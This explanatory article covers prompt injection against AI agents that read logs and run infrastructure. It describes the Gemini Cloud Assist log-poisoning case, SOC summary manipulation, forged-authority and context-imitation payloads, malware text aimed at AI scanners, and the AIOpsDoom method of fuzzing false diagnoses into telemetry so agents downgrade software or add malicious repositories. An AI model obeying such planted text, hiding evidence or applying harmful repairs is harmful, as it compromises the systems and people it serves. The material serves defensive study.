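# Security risks of running computer infrastructure through AI agents: prompt injection in logs, tickets and configuration files

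## How AI agents run infrastructure, and why text can redirect them

An infrastructure agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that reads operational data and can run commands on servers, networks or cloud accounts. Companies use these agents for work that on-call engineers otherwise do by hand, such as diagnosing and fixing a slow website or a firewall that blocks legitimate traffic. An engineer can ask for this in plain language, or a monitoring system can start the agent automatically, even when nobody is awake. Much of the text that an agent reads comes from strangers, and a language model cannot reliably tell their words from its owner's instructions. Someone who can get a sentence into a log file may therefore be able to influence what the agent does to the server.

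Most of that material is telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that a computer system records as it runs. Logs record single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use, and a trace follows one request through every service that handles it. Monitoring products collect and store this data for searching, and raise an alert when a number crosses a threshold or a pattern looks unusual. Engineers also use tickets, source code, records of recent changes and runbooks, which are written procedures for known faults. Operations teams have automated parts of this work for decades. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, that language models now let one system work across all of these tools and combine reading, reasoning and acting in a single loop. Natural language then becomes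 the control layer that operates the tools, so teams can no longer treat it as a harmless interface.

### One incident from alert to repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, the first security analysis of these agents, divide the work into activation, analysis and the submission of a solution. An illustrative incident in Microsoft's documentation for its product Azure SRE Agent runs through all three. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the trade of keeping large online services up.)

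At 3:47 in the morning PagerDuty, a service that pages engineers on call, reports high memory use on a production application. The alert activates the agent, which acknowledges the incident and starts work. A ticket or a chat message can also activate it, and the trigger may pass through several systems first. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a set-up from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which an alarm goes to a notification service, which starts a small program. The program signs the alarm message with a secret key and posts it to the agent. The signature shows that the message came through the customer's own alarm system, but not who wrote the text inside it.

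To analyse the problem, the agent next queries the monitoring system and finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours. It checks the deployment history, which has no recent entries, and retrieves a note from its own memory of past incidents that a restart solved the problem last time. Investigations often take several rounds, with the result of one query shaping the next. In a firewall case, the AWS agent reads firewall logs, network flow logs, routing tables, firewall policies and the record of recent changes to the account. The agent chooses what to read as it investigates, so an attacker only has to plant a sentence where a sensible investigation would look. If an agent keeps its conclusions for later use, as in Microsoft's example, a false one could resurface weeks later in a different incident.

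Finally, the agent posts a proposal to restart the application in the incident thread, with its evidence and buttons to approve or deny it. An engineer approves. The agent restarts the application, checks that memory use has fallen to 42% and marks the incident as resolved. Engineers call a change that fixes a diagnosed fault a remediation.

### Agents that advise and agents that act

Agents differ in how much of the remediation they carry out themselves. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish agents that leave the repair to a human operator from agents that handle the whole incident alone. Bilal and colleagues use a finer scale, which runs from a read-only assistant to a system that continuously makes changes and verifies the results. They define each level by the agent's read tools, its write tools, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as a policy check or a person's approval. An agent that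 can draft a configuration change but not apply it falls somewhere in the middle. Their survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much weaker evidence for agents that make changes.

Current products differ in how much they can change. AWS DevOps Agent, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, 2026), mostly advises. According to AWS's security documentation, its built-in tools cannot alter a customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, reports that Azure SRE Agent became generally available the same month. This agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions cover, except deletions and anything that touches Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. It starts with read-only access, and the customer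 has to grant any further permissions.

Azure SRE Agent also has two run modes. In Review mode it waits for approval before changing infrastructure, and in Autonomous mode it acts at once and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft's guide to the modes, Review is the default for the agent as a whole, but Autonomous is the default for each incident response plan, and the agent-wide setting applies only where a plan has none of its own. A customer who overlooks the second default may let the agent act without approval unintentionally. Unattended operation is already routine inside Microsoft. *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that the agent has handled more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with up to 50% resolved without a human. These are the vendor's own figures, and "up to 50%" could mean a much lower share overall, but even that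 would involve many unattended decisions.

Vendors are also connecting their agents to other companies' products and giving them more tasks. Microsoft offers connectors through which its agent can read an application's logs in Azure and then inspect a database table in AWS. New Relic (2026), a monitoring company, has linked its group of agents, New Relic Autopilot, to AWS DevOps Agent so that they can investigate incidents together. AWS has also launched a successor to DevOps Agent, AWS Ops Agent, which, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, can review changes before they reach production as well as help resolve faults. Connections between products mean that text from one system, or conclusions that one agent drew from it, can reach another agent with different powers.

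Advisory agents are a security risk even though a person decides whether to act on their advice. An engineer who asks for a diagnosis at four in the morning is inclined to accept a plausible one, and if the agent got it from an attacker, the engineer may do the damage using their own permissions. Pasquini and colleagues designed their automated attack, AIOpsDoom, so that the false repair looks like one a competent human would approve.

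### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When an agent investigates an incident, the software around the model assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the engineer's request, and the results of every query so far. Markers in the sequence identify the source of each part, and training teaches models to give some parts more weight than others. But this is only a learned tendency, and no mechanism inside the model prevents a sentence in a query result from having the effect of a command.

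Developers have largely solved a related problem in older software, SQL injection. An attacker types database code into a web form, and a carelessly built website passes it to the database, which runs it. The standard remedy is to send the database the query and the user's input separately, so that it never interprets the input as code. Language models have no separate channel for data. *Balancing speed and safety*, AWS's guidance for teams that use coding agents, treats it as a design constraint that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data within one context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. A Center for Internet Security report, summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that targeted training helps but does not protect sufficiently.

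Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's wishes instead of its user's. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, after Riley Goodside had shown that a user's input could make applications built on the model GPT-3 drop their assigned task. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the model's input, as in Goodside's demonstrations, and indirect when the text is in data that the model reads while working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced the indirect form and showed that an attacker without access to the conversation could take over the chat assistant in Microsoft's Bing search engine by planting text in a web page.

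Indirect prompt injection matters more for infrastructure agents, because few companies let strangers talk to the agent that runs their servers, but nearly all let strangers send requests to the servers. The planted text can be a false statement about the cause of a problem, with a harmful remedy attached. It doesn't need to look like an order, because the agent's task is to find a cause and a remedy.

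### Why clean logs do not help

Attackers were tampering with logs long before language models read them. In classic log injection, an attacker submits input containing special characters, such as a line break inside a username, and the application copies it into the log unchanged. The text after the line break then looks like a separate, genuine entry. Variants cut a log short or corrupt its structure. Attackers usually do this to hide an intrusion or mislead investigators. The well-understood remedy is to encode the special characters and store entries in a strict format that keeps input within its field.

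That remedy protects the boundaries between entries, but an attack on an infrastructure agent can leave every boundary intact. Suppose a web application records the address of the page each visitor came from. The visitor's browser supplies this detail, and anyone can set it to any text they like. If a request fails, the application logs the error together with that text, as its programmers intended. If the text is an English sentence about what caused the fault and how to fix it, the entry is still complete, correctly encoded and in the right field. It is also accurate, in the sense that a visitor did send those words. Pasquini and colleagues accordingly conclude that strict formatting and the usual sanitisation of input are ineffective against their attack. Escaping a line break changes how that character is stored, but a model can still read the sentence around it.

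They call their technique telemetry injection: an attacker gets a system to record chosen text in its own telemetry, for example by sending a request that fails. Telemetry includes traces and metrics as well as logs, and all three can carry such text. Earlier research on poisoning the data of automated defence systems assumed that the attacker was already inside the network, but telemetry injection needs only a public interface and an application that records some of what visitors send.

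### Borrowed authority

Planted text is dangerous mainly because the agent has permissions that the text's author lacks. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, gave this problem its name. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also tell it where to save debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to track which of its permissions it was using on whose behalf.

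A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that can be tricked by someone who lacks that authority. Infrastructure agents fit this description closely, and in one respect they are more vulnerable than the compiler, which took its instructions from a fixed place. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend a safeguard for agents that answer employees' questions. They would restrict each query to data the employee may see, before any results reach the model, instead of relying on written instructions to the agent. This works when the agent can use an employee's permissions. When an agent responds to an overnight alert, there is no such employee, so it acts under its own account.

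Under the principle of least privilege, that account should have only the permissions the agent's task needs. An agent that is only permitted to restart one application cannot install an old version of a database, even if a log entry contains text recommending it. But agents are attractive because they deal with unforeseen faults, and it is hard to know in advance which permissions those faults will require. Microsoft advises customers to start by giving an agent access to a single resource, and to grant access to a whole subscription, which can hold everything a company runs on Azure, only for development and testing.

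The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data sources. A company sets up an MCP server, a program that offers the agent a list of tools, for example to search tickets or change a setting. When the agent calls a tool, the result enters the model's input as text. One connection can therefore give the agent both new material from outsiders and new powers. The built-in tools of AWS DevOps Agent, for example, hardly change anything, but customers can attach their own MCP servers, and a single one can turn a product that mostly advises into one that makes changes. AWS warns that these servers may lack the same controls and urges customers to allow them only read-only actions.

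### Two conditions and the channels that meet them

Most known attacks depend on the agent reading text that an outsider can influence and having permissions that the outsider lacks. The outsider can be an employee who is allowed to label cloud resources but not to open the production database, and AWS lists such authorised users among the more likely attackers. Some agent platforms also have flaws that let an intruder in through weak access rules, without any planted text.

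Under AWS's division of responsibilities, customers must handle a good part of both conditions. They must scope the agent's permissions properly, which is laborious but feasible. They must also make sure that all connected sources contain trusted data, which is close to impossible for anyone who runs a public website, because its logs record what the public does. The channels below differ mainly in who can write to them and when the agent reads them.

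| Channel | Who can put text there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and traces | Anyone whose requests the system records | During analysis, in query results |
| Alerts | Anyone whose input an error report or alert repeats | At activation |
| Tickets and bug reports | Customers; on open projects, the public | At activation, or in a search for related cases |
| Project files | Contributors, and authors of third-party packages | While it examines code and documentation |
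| Settings files | Anyone who can change the files that configure the agent | At the start of a session, often as standing instructions |
| The chat itself | Anyone with access to the conversation | Immediately, as a request |

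## Assistants that only explain logs: Gemini Cloud Assist and a test on security analysts' tools

Many assistants for operations staff only read logs and explain them, so text planted in a log does harm mainly by misleading the person who reads the explanation. Security researchers demonstrated this problem in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, and others have measured it in laboratory tests. Malware authors have also started to write text meant to influence the AI tools that security analysts use.

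### A poisoned log entry in Google Cloud

Gemini Cloud Assist is Google's AI assistant for its cloud customers. Customers searching their logs in Log Explorer can click "Explain this log entry" to have the assistant explain an event. Tenable, which sells security products for cloud and AI systems, reports in *The Trifecta* (2025) that its researchers noticed the assistant worked from the raw text of the logs. They wondered whether an outsider could put instructions there.

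They set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that runs when someone sends a request to its web address. They sent the function a request with instructions for the model in the User-Agent header, where a browser normally identifies itself. Google's logging service recorded the instructions as it would a browser's name. Acting as the victim, they then asked the assistant to explain the log entry. The model's input included both the entry and the request for an explanation, and the model followed the planted instructions.

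Google's log entries consist of named fields inside curly brackets. The planted text began with characters that appear to close the field and the brackets around it, so the rest of the text looked to the model as if it were outside the log entry.

The victim saw a summary that contained the attacker's message and a link. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*, the link in the demonstration led to a phishing page, a fake page that collects Google account passwords. The victim did not see the planted text itself, because the interface shortened the prompt and showed it in full only to users who opened a section called "Additional prompt details". An engineer who would never click a link in a strange email might well click one in a log summary from Google's own assistant.

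Even without the button, any question that led the assistant to look through the logs could bring in the poisoned entry. Tenable's example is a user asking why an application works for some people and fails for others. The attacker did not need an account. Tenable lists ten Google Cloud services whose public addresses could receive the text, and notes that an attacker could send it to all of them indiscriminately and wait for somebody to ask about their logs.

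Tenable also describes a more serious possible attack, which would use the assistant's permission to query the Cloud Asset API, an interface to the inventory of everything a customer runs on Google Cloud. An attacker could have planted text instructing the assistant to look up badly configured access rules and put the results in a link that would send them to the attacker when clicked. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible", but demonstrated only the phishing link. Its formal advisory of March 2025, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, adds unauthorised actions through connected services to the potential outcomes and rates the flaw as medium severity. That rating seems fair for what the researchers showed, since the victim still had to click the link and fall for the phishing page.

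Tenable reported the flaw to Google on 19 December 2024, and Google told Tenable on 5 March 2025 that it was fixed. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links. If the model produces a link, the interface shows the address as plain text. This removes the easiest way to steal a password or send data out through a click. But the change affects only links, and a summary can still do harm by misstating the cause of a fault or the origin of an attack.

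### Summaries that blame the wrong machine

Security analysts are especially exposed to that kind of harm. Many work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The logs they read record what attackers do, so attackers write part of the evidence. AI assistants help these teams sort alerts by urgency, known as triage, and summarise events that nobody has time to read in full.

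LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three small demonstrations from 2025 by a consultant at the company, which sells managed security services. The consultant planted instructions in a request to a web server, in the username of a failed remote login, and in the username and domain of a failed Windows login. In each case the model's summary gave a false network address for the source of the event and, as instructed, didn't mention the change. The Windows summary also attributed the failed login to a workstation in the payroll department and included advice to investigate the false address. An analyst who followed it would have investigated the wrong machine while the attacker worked elsewhere.

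Documentation had suggested that Windows usernames could hold only 20 characters, too few for most instructions. The consultant tried 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain, and Windows logged them all. Microsoft decided that this did not need an immediate fix. Each demonstration used only one log entry, and LevelBlue does not name the models it tested, so the demonstrations show that the attack can work but not how often.

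### Poisoning the Watchtower

Pandey and Bhujang measured that in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026). They had one model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, play the analyst's assistant in three tasks: labelling log entries as malicious or benign, summarising incidents, and advising on remediation. They tried four classes of planted text and four ways of setting up the assistant, which makes 48 conditions across the three tasks. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 were malicious. The classes differ in how the text tries to influence the model:

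- A **direct override** orders the model to abandon its task or to call the entry harmless.
- A **persona hijack** forges authority, for example by posing as a message from a security administrator.
- **Context manipulation** imitates the structure of the log or of the surrounding prompt, so that the planted text seems to be genuine material from the system.
- An **obfuscated payload** disguises the instruction, for example by encoding it.

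In the labelling task, direct overrides never got a malicious entry labelled benign. Persona hijacks suppressed 68% of malicious entries, or roughly 80 of the 120, when the assistant had no protection. The highest success rate was in summaries, where context manipulation worked in 96% of trials without defences.

Developers have trained models for years to resist orders to ignore previous instructions, which probably explains the zero. Forged authority and imitated structure are harder to train against because genuine operational data contains real versions of both. For example, a real administrator may well leave a note that a scan was authorised. Summaries may be more vulnerable than labels because a summary is supposed to repeat text from the log, and the model has to decide sentence by sentence what to include.

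Direct overrides scored zero in this test but have worked elsewhere. LevelBlue's planted texts were plain orders, and three different models obeyed them. Those orders asked for a changed detail in a summary, which may be easier to obtain than a false verdict on an attack. Pandey and Bhujang also ran their tests on a mock analyst, a fixed-rule program that stood in for the model. Its results differed substantially from the real model's, above all for direct overrides. A company that tests its defences only against a simulation could therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

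The study has clear limits. Its model, gpt-4o-mini, was small even when OpenAI released it in July 2024. The logs were artificial and lacked the volume and disorder of a real company's records. The model had no tools, so the experiment measured only changes in its text, not their possible consequences. Pandey and Bhujang recommend repeating the measurements whenever a model or prompt changes.

### How much the defences helped

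With a plain prompt, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. Structured prompting reduced this to 17.3%. The developer uses clear markers to separate the log data from the instructions and tells the model to treat everything between the markers as evidence. An attacker can weaken this separation by imitating the markers.

Keyword filtering, which removes or masks suspicious phrases before the model reads them, averaged 13.2%. A filter works best on wording its author expected. A sentence claiming that an administrator has already reviewed the event may contain no suspicious phrase, and encoded text contains none until the model decodes it.

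Constrained output, which limits the model's answer to a fixed form, had the lowest average, 11.8%, but it raised the success rate of one attack from 15% to 33%. A likely explanation is that it restricts the answer without changing the evidence the model bases it on. A model that can write freely may label an entry benign but mention that it contains a strange instruction, or it may decline to decide. A model that has to choose from a short list of labels can't express such doubts, and the planted text may be enough to change its choice.

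The averages also overstate how well the defences work, because they include attacks that hardly ever succeeded, while an attacker can choose the most effective one. Context manipulation still succeeded in 38% of summaries under constrained output, more than three times the average attack success rate against that defence.

Constrained output looks much better in a different experiment. Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, tested agents for digital forensics, the examination of computers after a break-in, and presented the work in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference. The agent collected evidence through Velociraptor, a tool that can inspect many machines at once. Nakajima assumed that the attacker already controlled a Windows computer and had created a scheduled task on it. The task's settings contained text that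 combined imitated structure with forged authority: it seemed to close the surrounding data, then claimed to come from a security administrator and told the agent to report that it had found no threat.

Nakajima gave four models four versions of the analyst's request, with 50 trials for each combination. The table shows how often the agent hid the evidence.

| Analyst's request | gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gpt-oss-120B | qwen3-235B |
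|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict format with set steps | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The same model could go from complete resistance to complete failure when the analyst phrased the request differently. Nakajima attributes the resistance to the strict request's format and fixed objectives, whose effects are hard to separate. That request also set out the steps of the review, named the kinds of suspicious activity to look for, and required reasons and a list of notable tasks. The casual request asked only for a one-sentence impression. An assistant that has to list its evidence has less room to skip it than one that only has to choose a label, which may be why the two studies disagree about restricting the output. Developers can set a strict format for automated triage,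 but an analyst typing a quick question during an incident is likely to write something closer to the casual version.

Nakajima also tried limiting the agent's permissions. That stopped the attacks in which planted text made the agent run commands, but the agent could still hide evidence or point the analyst at a harmless task, because it needs only read access to give a misleading answer.

### Why a search for "benign" misses poisoned summaries

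A security team might try to catch manipulated answers automatically by looking for entries that the assistant calls benign but another detector has flagged. This can work for labels, because a successful attack on a label has to make the assistant answer "benign" or an equivalent.

An attack on a summary can succeed without getting the word "benign" into it. The summary may leave out the malicious request and describe everything else correctly. It may present the intrusion as scheduled maintenance, or report it in full with the wrong source address, as in LevelBlue's demonstrations. The check lets all of these summaries through because they contain no benign label, and a test that counts only explicit labels will underestimate how often attacks on summaries succeed. To detect an omission, somebody has to compare the summary with the original logs, which is the work the summary was meant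 to save.

### Few logs, more danger

The amount of surrounding material also affects the outcome. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised network logs. The planted text was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as the incident contact. An analyst who wrote to that address would have told the attacker what the team knew.

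The set-up used retrieval, in which software searched the logs for entries relevant to the analyst's question and passed only those to the model. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of all runs. With ten logs, one of them poisoned, it succeeded in 60.4%. With fifty logs and one poisoned entry it never succeeded, even though the entry reached the model every time. With a hundred, the search did not select the poisoned entry. A success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the model resisted the poisoned text or that it never received it. A test that does not record which of these happened provides little evidence about safety.

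Large volumes of logs are still a poor defence, because analysts try to filter a day's records down to a handful of suspicious entries, and the attack did best under those conditions. With ten logs, planted text in the style of a security event succeeded in 55.6% of runs, and in every run with one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B. The search can also help the attacker, since a poisoned entry that mentions failed logins will match a question about failed logins.

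Repeating the injected text seems to make an attack less effective. When the researchers put several poisoned entries among the ten logs, the success rate fell to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise. Researchers at Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, saw a similar pattern when they asked seven models to find malicious code. According to Techzine's *Cloudflare*, reassuring comments that made up less than 1% of a file nearly halved the detection rate, while large numbers of repeated comments made the models more likely to treat the code as suspicious.

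### The person at the end of the chain

Tenable's researchers played the victim in their own test, and the other experiments measured only what the models wrote. None of these experiments tested whether working analysts would act on a poisoned summary, so the evidence that a false summary can lead to real damage is indirect.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations who had used language models, and asked them to rate five risks. Over-reliance on the model got the highest rating in almost all the interviews. A few participants admitted that they did not always check its output, and blamed time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and habit. One manager described how staff skip a review because it is easier, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Participants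 also worried more about attacks the model would miss than about false alarms, which had been the main complaint in earlier studies of SOC work.

The researchers had left prompt injection off their list because they wanted to ask about consequences rather than techniques, but participants kept bringing it up. Many wanted the model to give reasons and sources so that they could check its answers, though one engineer noted that a model can give sound reasoning even when it is wrong. Analysts may therefore trust a poisoned explanation more than a poisoned label. Thurner and colleagues recorded opinions and self-reports from people interested enough in language models to volunteer, so their results can't be used to estimate how often analysts accept a false summary.

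Ordinary mistakes in AI summaries also make an attack harder to notice, because an analyst who is used to them has little reason to suspect that someone caused the latest one on purpose. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reviews a study of AI summaries by Kramer and colleagues, which involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, even with no attacker involved. Summaries that analysts and the AI wrote together were more readable and consistent, and could take less effort.

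### Text for analysts' tools in real malware

Attackers have already begun to write prompt injections for these tools, mostly for those that examine suspicious files. In June 2025 somebody uploaded half-finished malware to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the malware contained a direct order to forget all instructions and declare the file clean. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. Direct overrides also failed in Pandey and Bhujang's labelling task.

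A year later the text had become more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses spyware for Apple computers, which the researchers link with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned group. The spyware contains 38 fake system messages, surrounded by markers like those an AI triage tool might use to separate a sample from the tool's instructions. The messages report an expired access token, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures. They are meant to make the model treat its session as failing and abandon or shorten the analysis. This fits Pandey and Bhujang's category of context manipulation, the type of attack that was most effective against summaries.

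Another group tried to exploit a model's safety training. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script from an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. The attackers had written a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which has no effect on how the script runs. They apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. This would work without the model obeying the attacker. ESET, which sells security software, also describes a malicious software package that repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context window before the harmful part.

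Email filters face a subtler version of this attack. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI* reports that Sublime Security, an email security company, found phishing messages containing long harmless passages in type too small for people to see, including a sportswear newsletter and an entire romance novel. The passages are meant to make the message look innocent to a model and contain no instructions. The company saw a few dozen cases in one week of May 2026, but none in which the trick worked.

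None of these reports documents planted text fooling a tool during a real attack, and the attackers used files and emails rather than logs. The reports do show that criminals and government-aligned groups now expect their victims' defences to include a language model, and think it worth writing a few paragraphs to mislead it. ESET's Juraj Janosik, quoted in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), recommends combining AI analysis with methods such as sandboxing, which means running a suspicious file in isolation to observe what it does. ESET sells such products, but the technical point is sound, because a comment in a script can influence a model that reads the script without changing what the script does when it runs.

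## AIOpsDoom: planted errors that lead agents to harmful repairs

A poisoned log summary does damage only if a person or an agent acts on it. An infrastructure agent can make a repair itself or propose one that an engineer can approve with a click. Pasquini and colleagues, of RSAC Labs and George Mason University, built AIOpsDoom to test whether an outsider could control which repair the agent chooses. (AIOps stands for AI for IT operations.) Agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of 180 trials. The team released the work in August 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

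In the CyberWire interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini says the team chose these agents because they often have administrator privileges and can install software or change how a network routes traffic.

### What the attacker starts with

The attacker in this research is a visitor to a public website or online service, with no special privileges and no access to the logs. The attacker doesn't know which agent or language model the company uses, which details of a request end up in the telemetry, or whether a person approves repairs. Almost any company that uses an infrastructure agent on its public website is a possible target.

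The researchers also assumed that the defender does not expect this kind of attack, which was reasonable in 2025. Pasquini told CyberWire that the team had found a lot of research on these agents, but none that considered whether the telemetry they read could contain text from an attacker.

The attacker tries to get the agent to make a repair that weakens the system, for instance by installing software with a known flaw. The attacker then exploits that weakness by conventional means. Because the agent is never asked to break into anything, the planted text can recommend work that engineers routinely do.

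### Reconnaissance and planted errors

AIOpsDoom starts by mapping the target. A port scan shows which network services it offers, and often their versions. A crawler then records the requests a browser sends while somebody clicks through the site, and keeps those that accept input, such as logins, searches and additions to a shopping cart.

Once the attacker has chosen a harmful repair, a language model writes the text to plant. Pasquini and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the results of the scan, the alert they expected to cause and the repair they wanted. In one example, the repair was to open a particular network port, and the model wrote ten explanations of why failing logins made this necessary, each based on a different service from the scan. An attacker can tailor the text this way without knowing much about the target's technology.

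AIOpsDoom gets this text into the logs through telemetry injection, which means sending requests that fail and are logged as errors. It uses a fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to software. The fuzzer works through the requests that the crawler found and puts the text into one field at a time, including form fields, cookies and headers. It leaves login tokens and other critical fields unchanged. It also requests pages that don't exist, with the text in the address, so that logs that keep only the address still capture it. The fuzzer shuffles its requests before sending them because agents often read only the most recent entries, and shuffling makes each kind of error more likely to be among them. In one run against a test social network, 120 requests left 29 poisoned entries in the telemetry.

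### Getting the agent to look

Unlike most intruders, this attacker benefits from setting off an alarm, because the alarm starts the agent. In the main trials, the monitoring system raised an alert after more than 100 failed requests in a minute. The fuzzer can easily produce that many, so the same requests can plant the text and start the agent. Where outsiders can file tickets, the attacker can report a fault instead, and choose when the agent starts and what the report says.

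Some agents check the system on a schedule, so the attacker can leave a trail of errors and wait, without needing to trigger an alert. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the combination of agent and model that had best resisted the attack in the main trials, and it still worked in 11 of 15 runs. In another test, on the social network, 30 failed logins in a minute set off the alert, and the attack succeeded in all ten runs.

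Once the agent or an engineer has made the repair, the attacker exploits the weakness it introduced. In the paper's example, the agent replaces a database with an old version that has a publicly known flaw. In the trials, an attack counted as successful when the agent submitted the harmful repair, so they did not measure how often an attacker could then break in.

### A false cause with a plausible fix

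The planted text follows a pattern that the researchers call adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is a known problem in AI training where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job properly. Pasquini's example in the interview is a robot vacuum cleaner scored on how much dust it collects. It can raise its score by dropping the dust back on the floor and collecting it again. In the adversarial version, an attacker puts the shortcut where the system will find it.

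For an infrastructure agent, the shortcut is a ready-made answer in the planted text, which names a false cause for the incident and recommends a fix that would make sense if that were the cause. The false cause has to match what the agent is investigating, and the attacker can arrange this by choosing which errors to trigger. For example, the attacker can send a flood of requests for missing pages with text that blames a software version, or trigger failed logins with text about logins. The attacker can also use details from the port scan, such as the name of the web server, to make the explanation more specific.

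The term is partly an analogy, since nobody was training or rewarding the agents during these tests. But it captures how this attack differs from injecting an order to do something else. Here the agent keeps its original task, and the attacker gives it false evidence.

### An attack on a test social network

The paper follows one attack from start to finish. The target was a test social network made up of more than twenty small programs that work together, managed by an agent running on GPT-4o. The attacker planted text that attributed missing-page errors to a web server that did not support the site's current encryption, and recommended adding a new software source and upgrading the server from it. Whoever controls such a source can put any code in the upgrade.

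In one request, the fuzzer tried to follow another user and gave the planted text as that user's name. No such user existed, so the application logged an error with the whole text in place of the name. The many failed requests also set off an alert about the site's availability, which started the agent.

The agent began with sensible checks of the system's metrics, looking at network errors, dropped packets and memory use. In its fifth step it fetched the web server's logs, which contained the poisoned entries, and in its sixth it read the traces. It then reported that the web server was outdated and lacked the necessary encryption support, and recommended adding the attacker's software source and upgrading.

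A log entry about a failed attempt to follow someone has no reason to contain repair advice, but the agent used the advice. The explanation was also technically weak, because a server that cannot set up an encrypted connection never learns which page the visitor wants and so cannot reply that the page is missing. A tired engineer might still miss this, but the study did not test whether people would approve the repairs.

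The agent also made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the exact distribution and version of the web server and including them in its report, although the planted text had mentioned neither. Pasquini and colleagues saw agents do this often. An engineer who checks the version number will find it correct, and may then trust the rest of the report. The attacker could not have written such a convincing report alone, because some of its details came from inside the system.

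### How often it worked

For the main evaluation, the researchers used AIOpsLab, a set of test applications, faults and agents for research on automated operations. They attacked the social network, an online astronomy shop and a hotel reservation system. They tested two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash, which adds workflow supervision and lessons from earlier failures. Each design ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

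The attacker wanted one of three harmful fixes: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting, for example by switching health checks to unencrypted connections. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times on freshly installed machines. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. An attack counted as failed if the agent gave no answer within 35 actions.

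The table adds up the results that Pasquini and colleagues list for each combination in an extended version of the paper.

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 97% |
| Astronomy shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 92% |
| Hotel reservations | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 82% |
| All applications | 96% | 84% | 90% |

The attack's success rate varied little with the agent's design, at 91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash. The downgrade worked in 93% of trials and the other two fixes in 88%. The researchers attribute this difference to the downgrade looking most like normal incident response, and engineers often undo a recent update when something breaks.

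The hotel system was the hardest target because outsiders could write to only one place, the traces, which recorded only the addresses of requests. Web addresses cannot contain spaces or most punctuation, so software replaces these characters with codes, which left the planted text badly garbled. GPT-4o still accepted it as often as it accepted the text in the shop. GPT-4.1 accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two systems, and it also took longer. With the Flash agent on the hotel system, when the attacker wanted a malicious software source or a weaker setting, GPT-4.1 averaged about 29 actions before answering, while GPT-4o averaged 12 or 13. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, seems to have been less likely to base a diagnosis on text that looked broken.

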